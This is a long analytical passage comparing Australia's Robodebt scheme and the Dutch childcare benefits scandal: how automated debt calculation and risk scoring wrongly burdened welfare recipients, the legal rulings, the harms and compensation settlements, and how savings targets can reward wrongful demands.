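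If the employer had reported the exact 26 weeks of the job, averaging over those weeks would have given A$2,000 a fortnight and no debt. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year.

### How often the averages were wrong

Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Commission and found that almost no benefit recipient with earnings had a completely stable income while Robodebt was running. ANU Reporter notes that many also received benefits for only part of a financial year. In Austaxpolicy, Whiteford adds that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

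In 2014, before the scheme began, the department compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual figure. This shows that averaging was a poor way to work out what someone owed, though it does not establish how large the errors were or how many people owed nothing.

The harm this could do depended on how many people provided better information. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the Commission reasoned that around 60% of reviews would end in a debt that was probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, the department had in fact raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

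The online platform also had faults unrelated to averaging. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared. When an employer's name differed between the two sets of records, the software could treat one job as two and count the wages twice. The department had not tested the screens with users before it expanded from a limited release, which covered about 1,000 recipients in its last stage, to sending 20,000 letters a week.

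According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people over the life of the scheme, an average of about A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000, apparently because it also counts debts that did not depend on averaging.

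Some of the 433,000 people had been overpaid, and the department could have established this lawfully by obtaining their pay records. The Commission doubted that many of these overpayments were large enough to justify pursuing people years later, and said it was unknown how many cost more to recover than they were worth.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act, the amount of these benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The Act was designed this way because income support is meant to help people when they have little or no money, even if they earned well some months before. A person owed a debt only if they had been paid more than they were entitled to. To prove a debt, the department needed evidence of the person's income in the fortnights when it had paid the benefit.

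An annual total is not enough evidence of what a person earned in each fortnight. The same total could come from steady work, six months of work followed by six months of none, or many other patterns. Dividing it by 26 does not show which pattern is true. The department could rely on the average only if it had another reason to believe that the person's pay was constant, such as the person's own confirmation.

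The department said that it averaged income only as a last resort, when people had not taken the opportunity to provide anything better, and that the tax data was then the best available evidence. This defence has some merit, because recipients often know more about their own work than Centrelink does, and a benefit system can't function if people may simply ignore its questions. But the best available evidence may still be too weak to prove a debt. Averaging assumes that wages were steady, and a person's failure to answer a letter is not evidence that they were. The average was also often the best evidence available only because the department had not asked employers for the missing records, as its officers had done before 2015.

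In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The Federal Court reached much the same conclusion in 2021. It declared decisions invalid where the department had assumed that someone earned more than they reported, relied only on averaged tax data, and had no other evidence to support the assumption. The court did not rule out averaging when there is evidence that it reflects what the person earned.

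The 10% penalty was even harder to justify. To impose it, the department had to conclude that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. Its lawyers seem to have assumed that a debt produced by averaging proved this. In the worked example, the cleaner would have to pay a A$702 penalty despite having reported every dollar correctly.

### The reversal of the burden of proof

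Under Robodebt, the department notified recipients of a discrepancy, and they had to explain it or owe the money. The Commission concluded that the department had placed this onus on recipients, often for work they had done up to five years earlier.

Many recipients could not produce the proof of past income that the department demanded. When the scheme began, the department's website told people they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Some recipients did not want to approach a former boss because they had parted on bad terms or would have to reveal that they had been on welfare. The department was demanding something close to impossible from people in these positions, which is one way a public decision can degrade someone.

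Recipients also found it difficult to get a hearing. Staff who designed the letters had received advice on "behavioural insights", and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* describes how they deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. A Centrelink worker who spoke out in January 2017 said that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that the person or their employer had already supplied. Recipients might therefore have to find the same evidence again.

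Debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum, so people could not tell whether it had averaged their income or what they would need to show to change the result. Some never had a chance to respond, because the department wrote to former welfare recipients at the postal address or online account in its records, and many had moved or stopped checking the account years before. If they did not reply, the department averaged their income, and some first heard of the debt from a collector.

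The department also accused people without individual grounds, by treating a mismatch between two records as an overpayment and the overpayment as misreporting. Ministers added to the accusation by speaking of honest mistakes and fraud together, although the evidence before the Commission was that the level of welfare fraud was tiny. Averaging necessarily ignored when a claimant had been out of work, which was their most relevant circumstance.

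In the department's favour, it invited people to reply, and those who had their payslips and could use the website could sometimes disprove the debt. Robodebt may have given recipients with good records and some confidence the real chance to answer that Höfling's reading of the German object formula requires, though the process was still stressful and slow. It did not give that chance to people who had moved house or whose employer had gone out of business. The Kantian objection to using people as unpaid checkers applies to both groups, because the department knew from its own comparison that averaging usually gave the wrong figure.

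### Evidence of harm

The Commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". When the Federal Court considered the first settlement in 2021, 680 people filed objections, and Murphy observed that many described shame and hurt at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Others wrote of financial hardship, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. People who object to a settlement are not a representative sample, so their objections cannot show how common these feelings were. But they are direct evidence that some recipients experienced the scheme as an attack on their standing as well as a loss of money.

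People also suffered financially, taking out loans, using credit cards or drawing down their retirement savings to pay debts that had no lawful basis. A Senate committee heard that some private collection firms had used "coercive practices". According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, the committee also found that many people felt overwhelmed and lacked the confidence to dispute what they supposedly owed. This may partly explain why so many paid.

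Two mothers gave evidence to the Commission about sons who had died by suicide. One was Jennifer Miller, whose son Rhys Cauzzo died in January 2017, aged 28, about ten weeks after a collection company began pursuing him for a debt of around A$17,000. The company sent six letters, called 13 times and sent texts, according to The New Daily (2023). The department later reduced the debt to zero. Miller told the Commission that the debt letter had worsened his existing mental health conditions, and that he had been very distraught when he phoned her. Brown's *Anguished mum tells how robodebt let down her late son* reports her saying that he had not let her know how much pressure he felt from the debts.

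Jarrad Madgwick died in 2019, aged 22. His mother, Kathleen Madgwick, testified that he had learned of a debt of about A$2,000 only hours earlier. Shepparton News reports that Centrelink had also just rejected his application for income support because he had accidentally provided the wrong document. According to Riotact, he told his mother he would not be paid because he owed the money.

Both men had sources of distress besides the debt. Cauzzo was already unwell, and Madgwick had just been refused a benefit he was hoping for. The timing, the record of the collectors' calls and what both men told their mothers are good evidence that the debts contributed, but they can't establish what would have happened without them. In Madgwick's case, it may make little sense to separate the debt from the refused benefit, since he connected the two himself.

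The Commission attributed deaths to the scheme. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from Robodebt and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". AAP quotes a passage in which Holmes wrote of people who took their lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them". These findings came from an inquiry that had heard evidence about particular people. Such evidence cannot establish how many deaths the scheme caused, because that estimate would require comparing people who received the debts with similar people who did not.

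### Two test cases and a refund

The government abandoned averaging only after recipients challenged it in the Federal Court. The first case, brought by an applicant named Masterton, did not produce a ruling. Masterton's fortnightly income had been irregular. The department recalculated the debt from other evidence and reduced it to nil, hoping to end the case.

In the second case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded. On 19 November 2019, shortly before formally settling, it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. On 27 November it consented to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. Because the government was no longer defending averaging, no judge had to decide between competing arguments about it.

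A class action began on the day of the announcement. The lead applicant was Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The main claim, for unjust enrichment, was that the government had taken money it had no right to and should give it back. A second claim, for negligence, sought damages for distress and stigma.

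In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on unjust enrichment. The government then said it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel whatever people had not yet paid. The Commission put the refunds at A$746 million, a little below the court's figure for the amount collected. People received most of this money in late 2020. The government settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin.

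The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. Refunds had already returned what people had paid towards the debts, so the new money mainly compensated them for the time they had gone without those funds. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* compares the payments to the interest people could have earned. About 394,000 people qualified, so the average payment was below A$300. People who had received an unlawful debt but never paid any of it got no money from the settlement.

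In approving the settlement, Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The negligence claim also seemed weak to him, so distress and stigma added little to the value of the settlement. A person whom the government had falsely called a debtor could recover the money and something like interest, but would have had trouble getting any compensation for the accusation.

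### The 2026 settlement

The royal commission made public thousands of documents, many of which the lawyers in the class action had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to bring a claim for misfeasance in public office, which would have required them to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

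The parties agreed to a new settlement in 2025. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) set aside the old orders and approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The judge thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, but the settlement meant that no court had to decide whether any official had committed misfeasance.

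The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million: A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Claimants will not receive all of the compensation money, because A$35 million of it goes to the company that helped fund the litigation, and smaller sums go to the people who led the cases and to court-appointed lawyers. According to the judgment, about 116,000 people had registered.

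Most of them can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. What they can receive depends on how the department calculated their debt and whether it collected any money.

| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Debt wholly based on averaging, and the government collected some or all of it | A$1,750, with no evidence required |
| Debt first based on averaging and later recalculated as less than the government had collected | A$1,750, with no evidence required |
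| Debt partly or wholly based on averaging, but the government collected nothing | A$1,000, on evidence of loss |
| Debt first based on averaging and later recalculated as equal to or more than the government had collected | A$1,000, on evidence of loss |
| Debt based only on income details the person gave after a Robodebt letter | None, and no individual assessment |
| Bereaved person with a psychiatric illness resulting from a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed | None, but can seek an individual assessment |

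Claimants who are individually assessed can receive much more. They can seek compensation for further financial losses, as well as up to A$20,000 for non-financial loss that followed from financial loss or physical harm and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, which courts can award when the way a wrong was done makes it worse, have no cap. If approved claims exceed the available money, these claimants will all receive proportionately less, but Beach expected them to get close to the full amount.

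The inclusion of bereaved people was new. To claim, they must have had a close personal relationship with the person who died, and must prove both their own illness and the connection between the death and the debt. The "materially contributed" standard is more realistic for a suicide than sole cause, and would allow a claim even if the person had already been unwell.

The administrators expect to make all fixed payments by February 2027 and finish the individual ones by the end of July 2028. The Department of Social Services promised in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that the money would not reduce anyone's current benefits, and said the first payments should arrive before the end of 2026. The income tax exemption still needed legislation.

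One objector complained that the settlement again required victims to produce evidence from a time when many of them could not afford to see a doctor or were in no state to keep records. This uncomfortably resembles the original scheme, but it is normal to require people claiming damages to prove their loss, and not normal to require people to disprove an alleged debt. The A$1,750 payment also requires no proof from those who repaid money.

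Five objections to the settlement concerned people who get nothing because they answered the first letter with their own income details. Their exclusion is reasonable as a matter of debt law, since the department calculated what they owed from their real earnings. But they received the same kind of letter as everyone else and also had to search for old payslips. Someone who spent weeks proving what they had earned in 2011 and turned out to owe A$40 has no claim under the settlement for how the department treated them.

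## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike many of the debts in Robodebt, which never existed, the debts in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were often valid under the law as the courts then read it. But they were far out of proportion to the parents' mistakes.

The scandal involved several practices, which popular accounts tend to merge into one story about an algorithm that branded parents as fraudsters. The tax administration's benefits division, Toeslagen, demanded back entire allowances over small faults. It investigated parents in groups and refused payment plans to those it considered to have acted with intent or gross negligence. The tax administration also recorded suspicions on a blacklist, and from 2013 Toeslagen used a self-learning risk score to choose which applications to check.

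### An allowance paid in advance

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at up to 96% for low-income families and a third for high-income ones. About 583,000 households receive the allowance, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on how Toeslagen used nationality.

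Toeslagen pays within eight weeks of an application, before it can check much, and settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents therefore don't have to pay the whole fee up front and wait for a refund, but a mistake in the application can leave them with a debt.

The arrangement relies on trust, and a criminal group exploited it. The group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed allowances in their names. The Bulgarians received some cash and went home. A University of Antwerp case study puts the loss at about €10 million. Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and this case increased that focus. The tax administration also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud controls.

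### Full repayment for a small fault

A parent who broke one condition of the allowance could lose all of it. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, as was paying the parent's share of the fees late or only in part. Toeslagen then reclaimed everything it had paid and stopped future payments.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000. The allowance covers 80%, or €8,000, and the parent owes the other €2,000 but pays only €1,800. A proportionate response would treat the childcare as having cost €9,800, which is what the provider received. The allowance should then have been 80% of €9,800, or €7,840, so the parent would repay €160. Under full recovery, the parent repays €8,000, 40 times the missing €200.

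Poorer families could lose more because they had received more. The table applies both methods to three invented families, each of which pays 90% of its share of a €10,000 bill.

| | High income | Middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €3,333 | €8,000 | €9,600 |
| Family's own share | €6,667 | €2,000 | €400 |
| Amount left unpaid | €667 | €200 | €40 |
| Proportionate recovery | €222 | €160 | €38 |
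| Full recovery | €3,333 | €8,000 | €9,600 |

The low-income family has left the smallest sum unpaid and faces the largest debt.

This severity came from how officials read the statute. The University of Antwerp explains that they took Article 26 of the general act on income-related schemes to rule out any proportionate reduction, and that the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, repeatedly upheld them. The court abandoned this reading in October 2019.

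A strict rule about parents' contributions has some purpose. Parents who pay part of the bill have a reason to object if a provider inflates it, and a parent who has paid nothing may be colluding. But a parent who has paid €1,800 of a €2,000 contribution has plainly been buying childcare. By recovering the full benefit anyway, the agency refused to consider the most relevant fact about the parent's conduct. That would have been degrading even if every official had been polite and every calculation correct.

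### The label of intent or gross negligence

A parent with an €8,000 debt might cope if they could repay it slowly. But the label "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*) could block both a personal payment plan and an out-of-court debt settlement, according to *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026), the Raad van State (Council of State) summary of a recent ruling.

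Toeslagen often applied the label without anyone having examined what the parent knew or intended, although the wording suggests that somebody had. Amnesty International, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry, reports that Toeslagen applied it by default to parents it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. Toeslagen used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

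The size of a debt is poor evidence of intent, particularly when full recovery has inflated it. In the example, the €8,000 demand exceeds the threshold, although the proportionate debt for the same €200 shortfall is €160, far below it. If an official had also marked the parent as a fraudster, the agency would have treated a debt inflated by its own method of calculation as proof of bad faith, and the parent would have had to repay the whole sum at once.

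### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 the tax administration set up a joint team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find people who organised fraud for others. It mostly investigated childcare providers. Tips came from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax administration. A tip might be that a childminder's timesheets did not add up, or that someone had logged in to several parents' accounts from one internet address.

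Staff then looked up the parents connected with the tip. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduces a request for parents' names, addresses, incomes, children, bank accounts and nationalities. Staff summarised the results in a "quick-scan", and colleagues met every two weeks to decide what to do next. They had no fixed policy and relied mainly on experience.

When Toeslagen suspected a childminding agency, it could stop the allowances of every parent who used the agency and leave them to prove that their own claims were sound. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that it had been disproportionately harsh with 232 families. Toeslagen had accused these parents without individual grounds, and it did not need a risk score to do so.

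Staff collected nationalities because they believed organised fraud often involved people from the same surroundings. In one case, the tax administration found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people. Someone had filed the returns from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Investigators suspected somebody was exploiting these taxpayers, not that the taxpayers themselves were cheating. In January 2014 Toeslagen nevertheless retrieved data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for an allowance since the start of 2013, including 6,047 applicants for childcare allowance.

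Amnesty International and the University of Antwerp write that Toeslagen investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, established only that staff had pulled their data. The tax administration said that no further investigation of these applicants followed, but the authority could not confirm this. The staff who wrote the quick-scan thought a shared neighbourhood was a more likely link than nationality. If nothing more happened, the case resembles the secret flag on the cleaner's file, except that the state had selected thousands of people by nationality alone.

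A month later, two identification numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and Toeslagen retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants. It judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters calling them to a tax office counter. Toeslagen had good reason to examine the claims that used those two numbers, but little reason to start with every recent Bulgarian applicant.

### The blacklist

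Staff at the tax administration recorded suspicions of fraud in a database called the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV). The database covered taxes as well as allowances, so many of the people in it had no connection with childcare. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) examined how the tax administration used the FSV to combat fraud, and whether the administration had properly controlled and logged access to it.

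More than 270,000 people were on the list, generally without knowing it. An entry could lead to closer checks or count against someone who asked for a payment plan. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million for violations that included having no legal basis for the list, leaving inaccurate and outdated entries on it, and keeping entries for too long.

Unlike the risk score, an entry on the list recorded what an official already suspected. But both could put parents under suspicion without giving them an accusation to answer, and parents who did not know that a suspicion was on file could not correct it.

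### How the risk score worked

Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, producing a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each month the software used the scorecard to give each new application or change a score between 0 and 1. The score was higher the more an application resembled past incorrect ones. The model was self-learning in the sense that Toeslagen regularly retrained it with new examples, which could add or remove indicators.

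Officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. Toeslagen described this slightly differently elsewhere, saying that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The director of Toeslagen told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents a large repayment after the end of the year. This is a sensible aim in a system that pays first and checks later.

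Officials could not see which indicators had raised an application's score, so they could not tell the parent what had looked wrong. They checked the data, often asked the parent for documents, and then decided whether to release the payment, which might be on hold in the meantime. Amnesty International reports that parents who tried to find out what evidence was missing often got no answer.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to the director, being non-Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. On the scorecard for May 2018, the nationality indicator was worth either 8 points or minus 1. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. It treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so claims that the score singled out dual nationals are mistaken, although the group investigators did collect data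 on second nationalities.

Nationality is somewhat relevant to entitlement, because foreigners can receive the allowance only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used nationality as a crude proxy, which raised the scores of foreign parents who met every condition.

The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. Toeslagen then removed it because it no longer helped predict which applications were wrong.

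A model of this kind can reproduce officials' past choices about whom to check. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 applicants both make mistakes in one application out of ten. If officials check 500 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 50 errors in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these results, with unchecked applications counted as correct, would rate the first group as five times as risky. The University of Antwerp argues that officials' targeting of foreigners biased the Dutch model through its training data. This is plausible but depends on how Toeslagen chose its training examples. The indicator also eventually lost its predictive value, which a self-reinforcing bias would tend to prevent.

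### The data protection authority's findings

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen had broken data protection law by storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk score, and using it to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two practices discriminatory as well, because nothing justified the difference in treatment. In January 2020 the system still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens, six years after the population register had stopped supplying them. Of these citizens, 3,400 had applied for childcare allowance.

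Computable reports that the data protection authority fined the finance minister, as head of the tax administration, €2.75 million for these violations. In a December 2021 letter to parliament, the junior finance minister recalled having accepted the report's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). In August 2021, however, the government had told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied, convincingly, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality.

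The data protection authority's inquiry took longer than planned, partly because the tax administration gave wrong answers. In July 2017 the tax administration said it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen conceded in April 2019 that this had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had misled the authority's investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

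### What happened to the families

The number of victims depends on when they were counted and who qualifies. The University of Antwerp estimates that there were 35,000 affected parents, with an average repayment demand of €27,500 to €30,000. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, according to Amnesty International. The state has since compensated 44,000, though reporting in 2026 cast doubt on that number.

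Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes or jobs, fell ill or broke up under the strain. Its sources, the parliamentary inquiry and press reports, are good evidence that these things happened but cannot show how common they were. People with low incomes or a migrant background were disproportionately affected.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2020. Accounts of the scandal often mention that parents lost custody of their children, but the count does not show that the debts caused the placements, because some of these families may have had other serious problems. In 2022 the office compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal and found no indication that being affected made child protection measures more likely. Such a comparison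 cannot rule out that debt was the deciding factor in particular families.

### How much of the harm the score caused

The University of Antwerp puts much of the blame on software. It says one algorithm searched parents' documents for the slightest mistake and triggered automatic recovery, while the risk score selected others for audit. It also says that people the score identified as potential fraudsters lost their allowances without any later assessment by an official.

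This last claim conflicts with the account of the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which reported that every application selected by the score was checked manually. The authority is the better source here because its investigators inspected the systems, obtained scorecards and took statements from staff. A manual check can still be poor, however. An official who knows only that the computer flagged an application as risky may keep looking until they find an error, and under full recovery almost any error would be enough to reclaim the whole benefit.

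The score probably selected too few applications to account for most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 7,200 from 2013 to the end of 2018, some of them from the same parents. Many of these applications must also have been correct or led to no large demand. The tax administration said that it did not use the scores to choose cases for group investigation, though investigators sometimes looked them up to add detail to a tip. The practice of full recovery also predated the score. For one family whose case reached court in The Hague, the first demands concerned 2007.

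If Toeslagen had kept the score but recovered money proportionately, the parent in the example might have waited for a payment, sent in some documents and repaid €160. If it had scrapped the score and changed nothing else, a parent caught by a tip or a routine check would still have owed €8,000 and might still have had no payment plan. On this comparison, the statute as courts and officials applied it accounts for most of the financial ruin.

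The score counted foreign nationality as a risk, so it exposed some parents to a harsh process that could ruin them and that they would otherwise have avoided. The number of these parents is unknown because nobody has published a comparison of the applications selected with and without the nationality indicator. The score also wronged people regardless of any debt. A parent who was selected partly for being foreign, and who could not find out why, had a legitimate complaint even if the official approved the application the next day.

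Amnesty International's report attributes less of the harm to the score than its title suggests, calling it a small but important part of the scandal. Blaming the algorithm for the rest of the harm would excuse the people who wrote, applied and upheld the rules.

### Compensation as a second test of respect

In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate the victims, and it soon promised at least €30,000 to each parent. It expected several thousand claims. The agency that had disbelieved parents now had to judge, within a reasonable time, whose claims were credible.

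Compensation has been slow. By the end of 2025 the agency had finished nearly all its general assessments of parents' cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report. But parents can also claim losses above the standard payment, and about 16,000 are still waiting for a decision on these claims. The agency was working on only 2,770 of them in August 2026, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (2026).

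Parents could pursue these claims through three routes, and in September 2026 the government added a fourth before settling how it would work. The agency could not tell the Council of State how long a claim generally takes. On 2 December the court therefore applied the statutory deadline of two weeks, which it acknowledged was unrealistic. It also kept the penalty for missing the deadline at zero until June 2027, so for now a parent who wins a ruling that the agency is late gains almost nothing from it. The court reasoned that a penalty would not speed up decisions and might slow them down, but it admitted that its approach is in tension with parents' right to effective legal protection.

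In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents compensated by the operation may not have been victims, citing seven people close to the operation and internal emails and memos. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises NRC's findings.

"Stop letters" told parents that their allowance was ending and gave them a chance to respond. The government treated parents as victims of bias if Toeslagen had stopped their allowance without sending one. Officials warned from the beginning that many of these parents had in fact received letters, and that records existed to prove it. Successive junior ministers blocked the use of those records. Earlier in 2026 the government's audit service confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

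The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It said nobody could reach a sound conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, which is a fair point about a figure based on insiders' estimates. It also said the letter records had been widely considered incomplete at the start, so the government had decided to prioritize parents' own accounts.

That decision was an understandable reaction to years of treating parents as liars. It also comes close to Luban's principle that a person's word should be trusted provisionally, but the ministers seem to have made the trust final by keeping contrary evidence from the officials who decided claims. Checking a letter register would not have insulted anyone if parents could see the entry and dispute it. The parents who are still waiting may have waited longer because of this generosity, since the same agency had to process tens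 of thousands of doubtful claims alongside theirs.

In an extreme case, a family received almost €700,000, but a court later found that, "with today's knowledge", the family had not been a victim of the scandal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026).

### The rulings of 25 November 2026

Two rulings published on the same day concerned people who were not satisfied with the repair operation. In the first, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that Toeslagen reclaimed considerable sums from her for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. It deducted part of the money from her housing, healthcare and child allowances, so each demand left the family less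 able to pay the next.

The state had accepted liability to the mother but argued that this did not extend to her children, who had already received a payment under a separate scheme. The court agreed that liability to a parent does not automatically create liability to a child, because the rules on childcare allowance protect the applicant. But it found that the state had breached a separate duty of care. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the state had to consider the children's interests, and it could foresee that eight years of large demands would put the family in serious financial trouble.

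The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children could not rely on the ruling as proof of liability. It has not yet decided what the children lost, and it urged both sides to settle. Even so, the court recognised that the agency must consider children's interests for their own sake, and not treat them merely as members of a debtor's household.

The Council of State's ruling concerned a woman who believed that Toeslagen had wrongly given her the label of intent or gross negligence. Parents who wrongly received this label can claim a payment. The agency rejected her claim, saying that its systems contained no sign of the label, and she objected that she could not check this. At the court's request, agency staff demonstrated at the hearing how they search the systems.

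According to the Raad van State, the agency need not hand over the entire debt collection file in such cases, but it cannot simply answer that there was no label. If the file shows that the agency refused a payment plan for another reason, it must disclose this. If the file contains nothing about a payment plan, the agency must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent has said. On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions about both rulings to the junior finance minister on behalf of three parties in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The agency has until early February 2027 to reinvestigate the woman's case and give her a new decision.

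## How an efficiency objective can reward wrongful demands

An agency can collect more by demanding money from people who owe nothing, provided enough of them pay. If managers judge a programme by how much it recovers, these wrongful payments look like success. The agencies behind Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal were both under pressure to recover money, although it is less clear how much of the damage that pressure caused.

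### Objectives, proxies and constraints

An objective is what people build a system to achieve and reward it for achieving. Formally, an agency scores each of its options, such as different ways of handling a thousand suspicious records, and chooses the one with the highest score.

A benefits agency is supposed to pay people what the law entitles them to, but it cannot directly observe whether it has done so for every claimant. It therefore scores its options by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for correct payment. The obvious proxy is money recovered, but managers may also count debts raised or reviews completed, which are easier to track from week to week. When someone pays a false debt, all three figures rise even though payments have become less correct.

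An agency can account for the people it wrongly accuses with a weight or a constraint. Let *S* be the money an option saves and *W* the number of people it wrongly accuses. With a weight, the agency chooses the option with the largest *S* − *pW*, where *p* is a dollar amount assigned to each wrongful accusation. With a constraint, it first discards every option that breaks a rule, such as a rule against demanding payment without evidence of a debt, and then chooses the remaining option that saves the most money. Under a weight, a large enough saving can outweigh the wrongful accusations at any fixed *p*, but a constraint excludes an option that breaks the rule no matter how much it saves.

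### What the agencies had to achieve

Officials first told ministers that Robodebt would save A$1.2 billion. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 projected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 a review. That was most of the savings in a A$1.7 billion welfare package. The government later extended the scheme to more years of earnings, and the Attorney-General's Department puts the savings budgeted from 2014-15 to 2021-22 at A$4.772 billion.

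The forecast was fundamentally flawed because officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies contained a proportionate amount of debt. Staff had reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and the royal commission thought that staff had probably found most of the debt already. Bajkowski (2022), citing Cabinet papers in *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live*, reports that senior ministers doubted key financial assumptions before the scheme became policy.

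Once the savings were in the budget, the department had to deliver them. Karen Harfield, a senior manager in the department, told the royal commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more reviews, according to The Canberra Times.

The evidence of targets for individual staff is weaker. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, former contract workers describe a minimum of 15 debts a week and say people who missed their targets effectively lost their jobs. The department denied setting weekly debt targets. Both accounts could be accurate, since one worker said team leaders set the number.

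A debt collector on commission earns as much from a false debt as from a real one of the same size. The department paid at least one private collector, Probe Group, a percentage of what it recovered, with no base rate, according to The Canberra Times' *Robo-debt collectors paid by commission and had KPIs, Senate inquiry hears*. The company's chief operating officer called this typical of the industry, but the tax office paid the same company a flat rate.

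Robodebt saved an estimated A$406 million, less than 9% of the budgeted amount. Running it, suspending it and winding it back cost A$971 million, so the government lost about A$565 million. That estimate predates the 2026 settlement, which could bring the loss to about A$1.1 billion. These figures cover only the government's finances. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the royal commission's report as saying that it had not tried to measure the wider costs to society.

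The Dutch tax administration's duty to recover the cost of its new fraud controls favours harsh penalties. Suppose that each check costs €200. In the earlier example of a parent who underpaid a childcare bill by €200, proportionate recovery brings in €160, so the agency would lose €40 per check even if every check found a genuine error like this one. Full recovery brings in €8,000, so the agency would break even if only one check in 40 found a fault.

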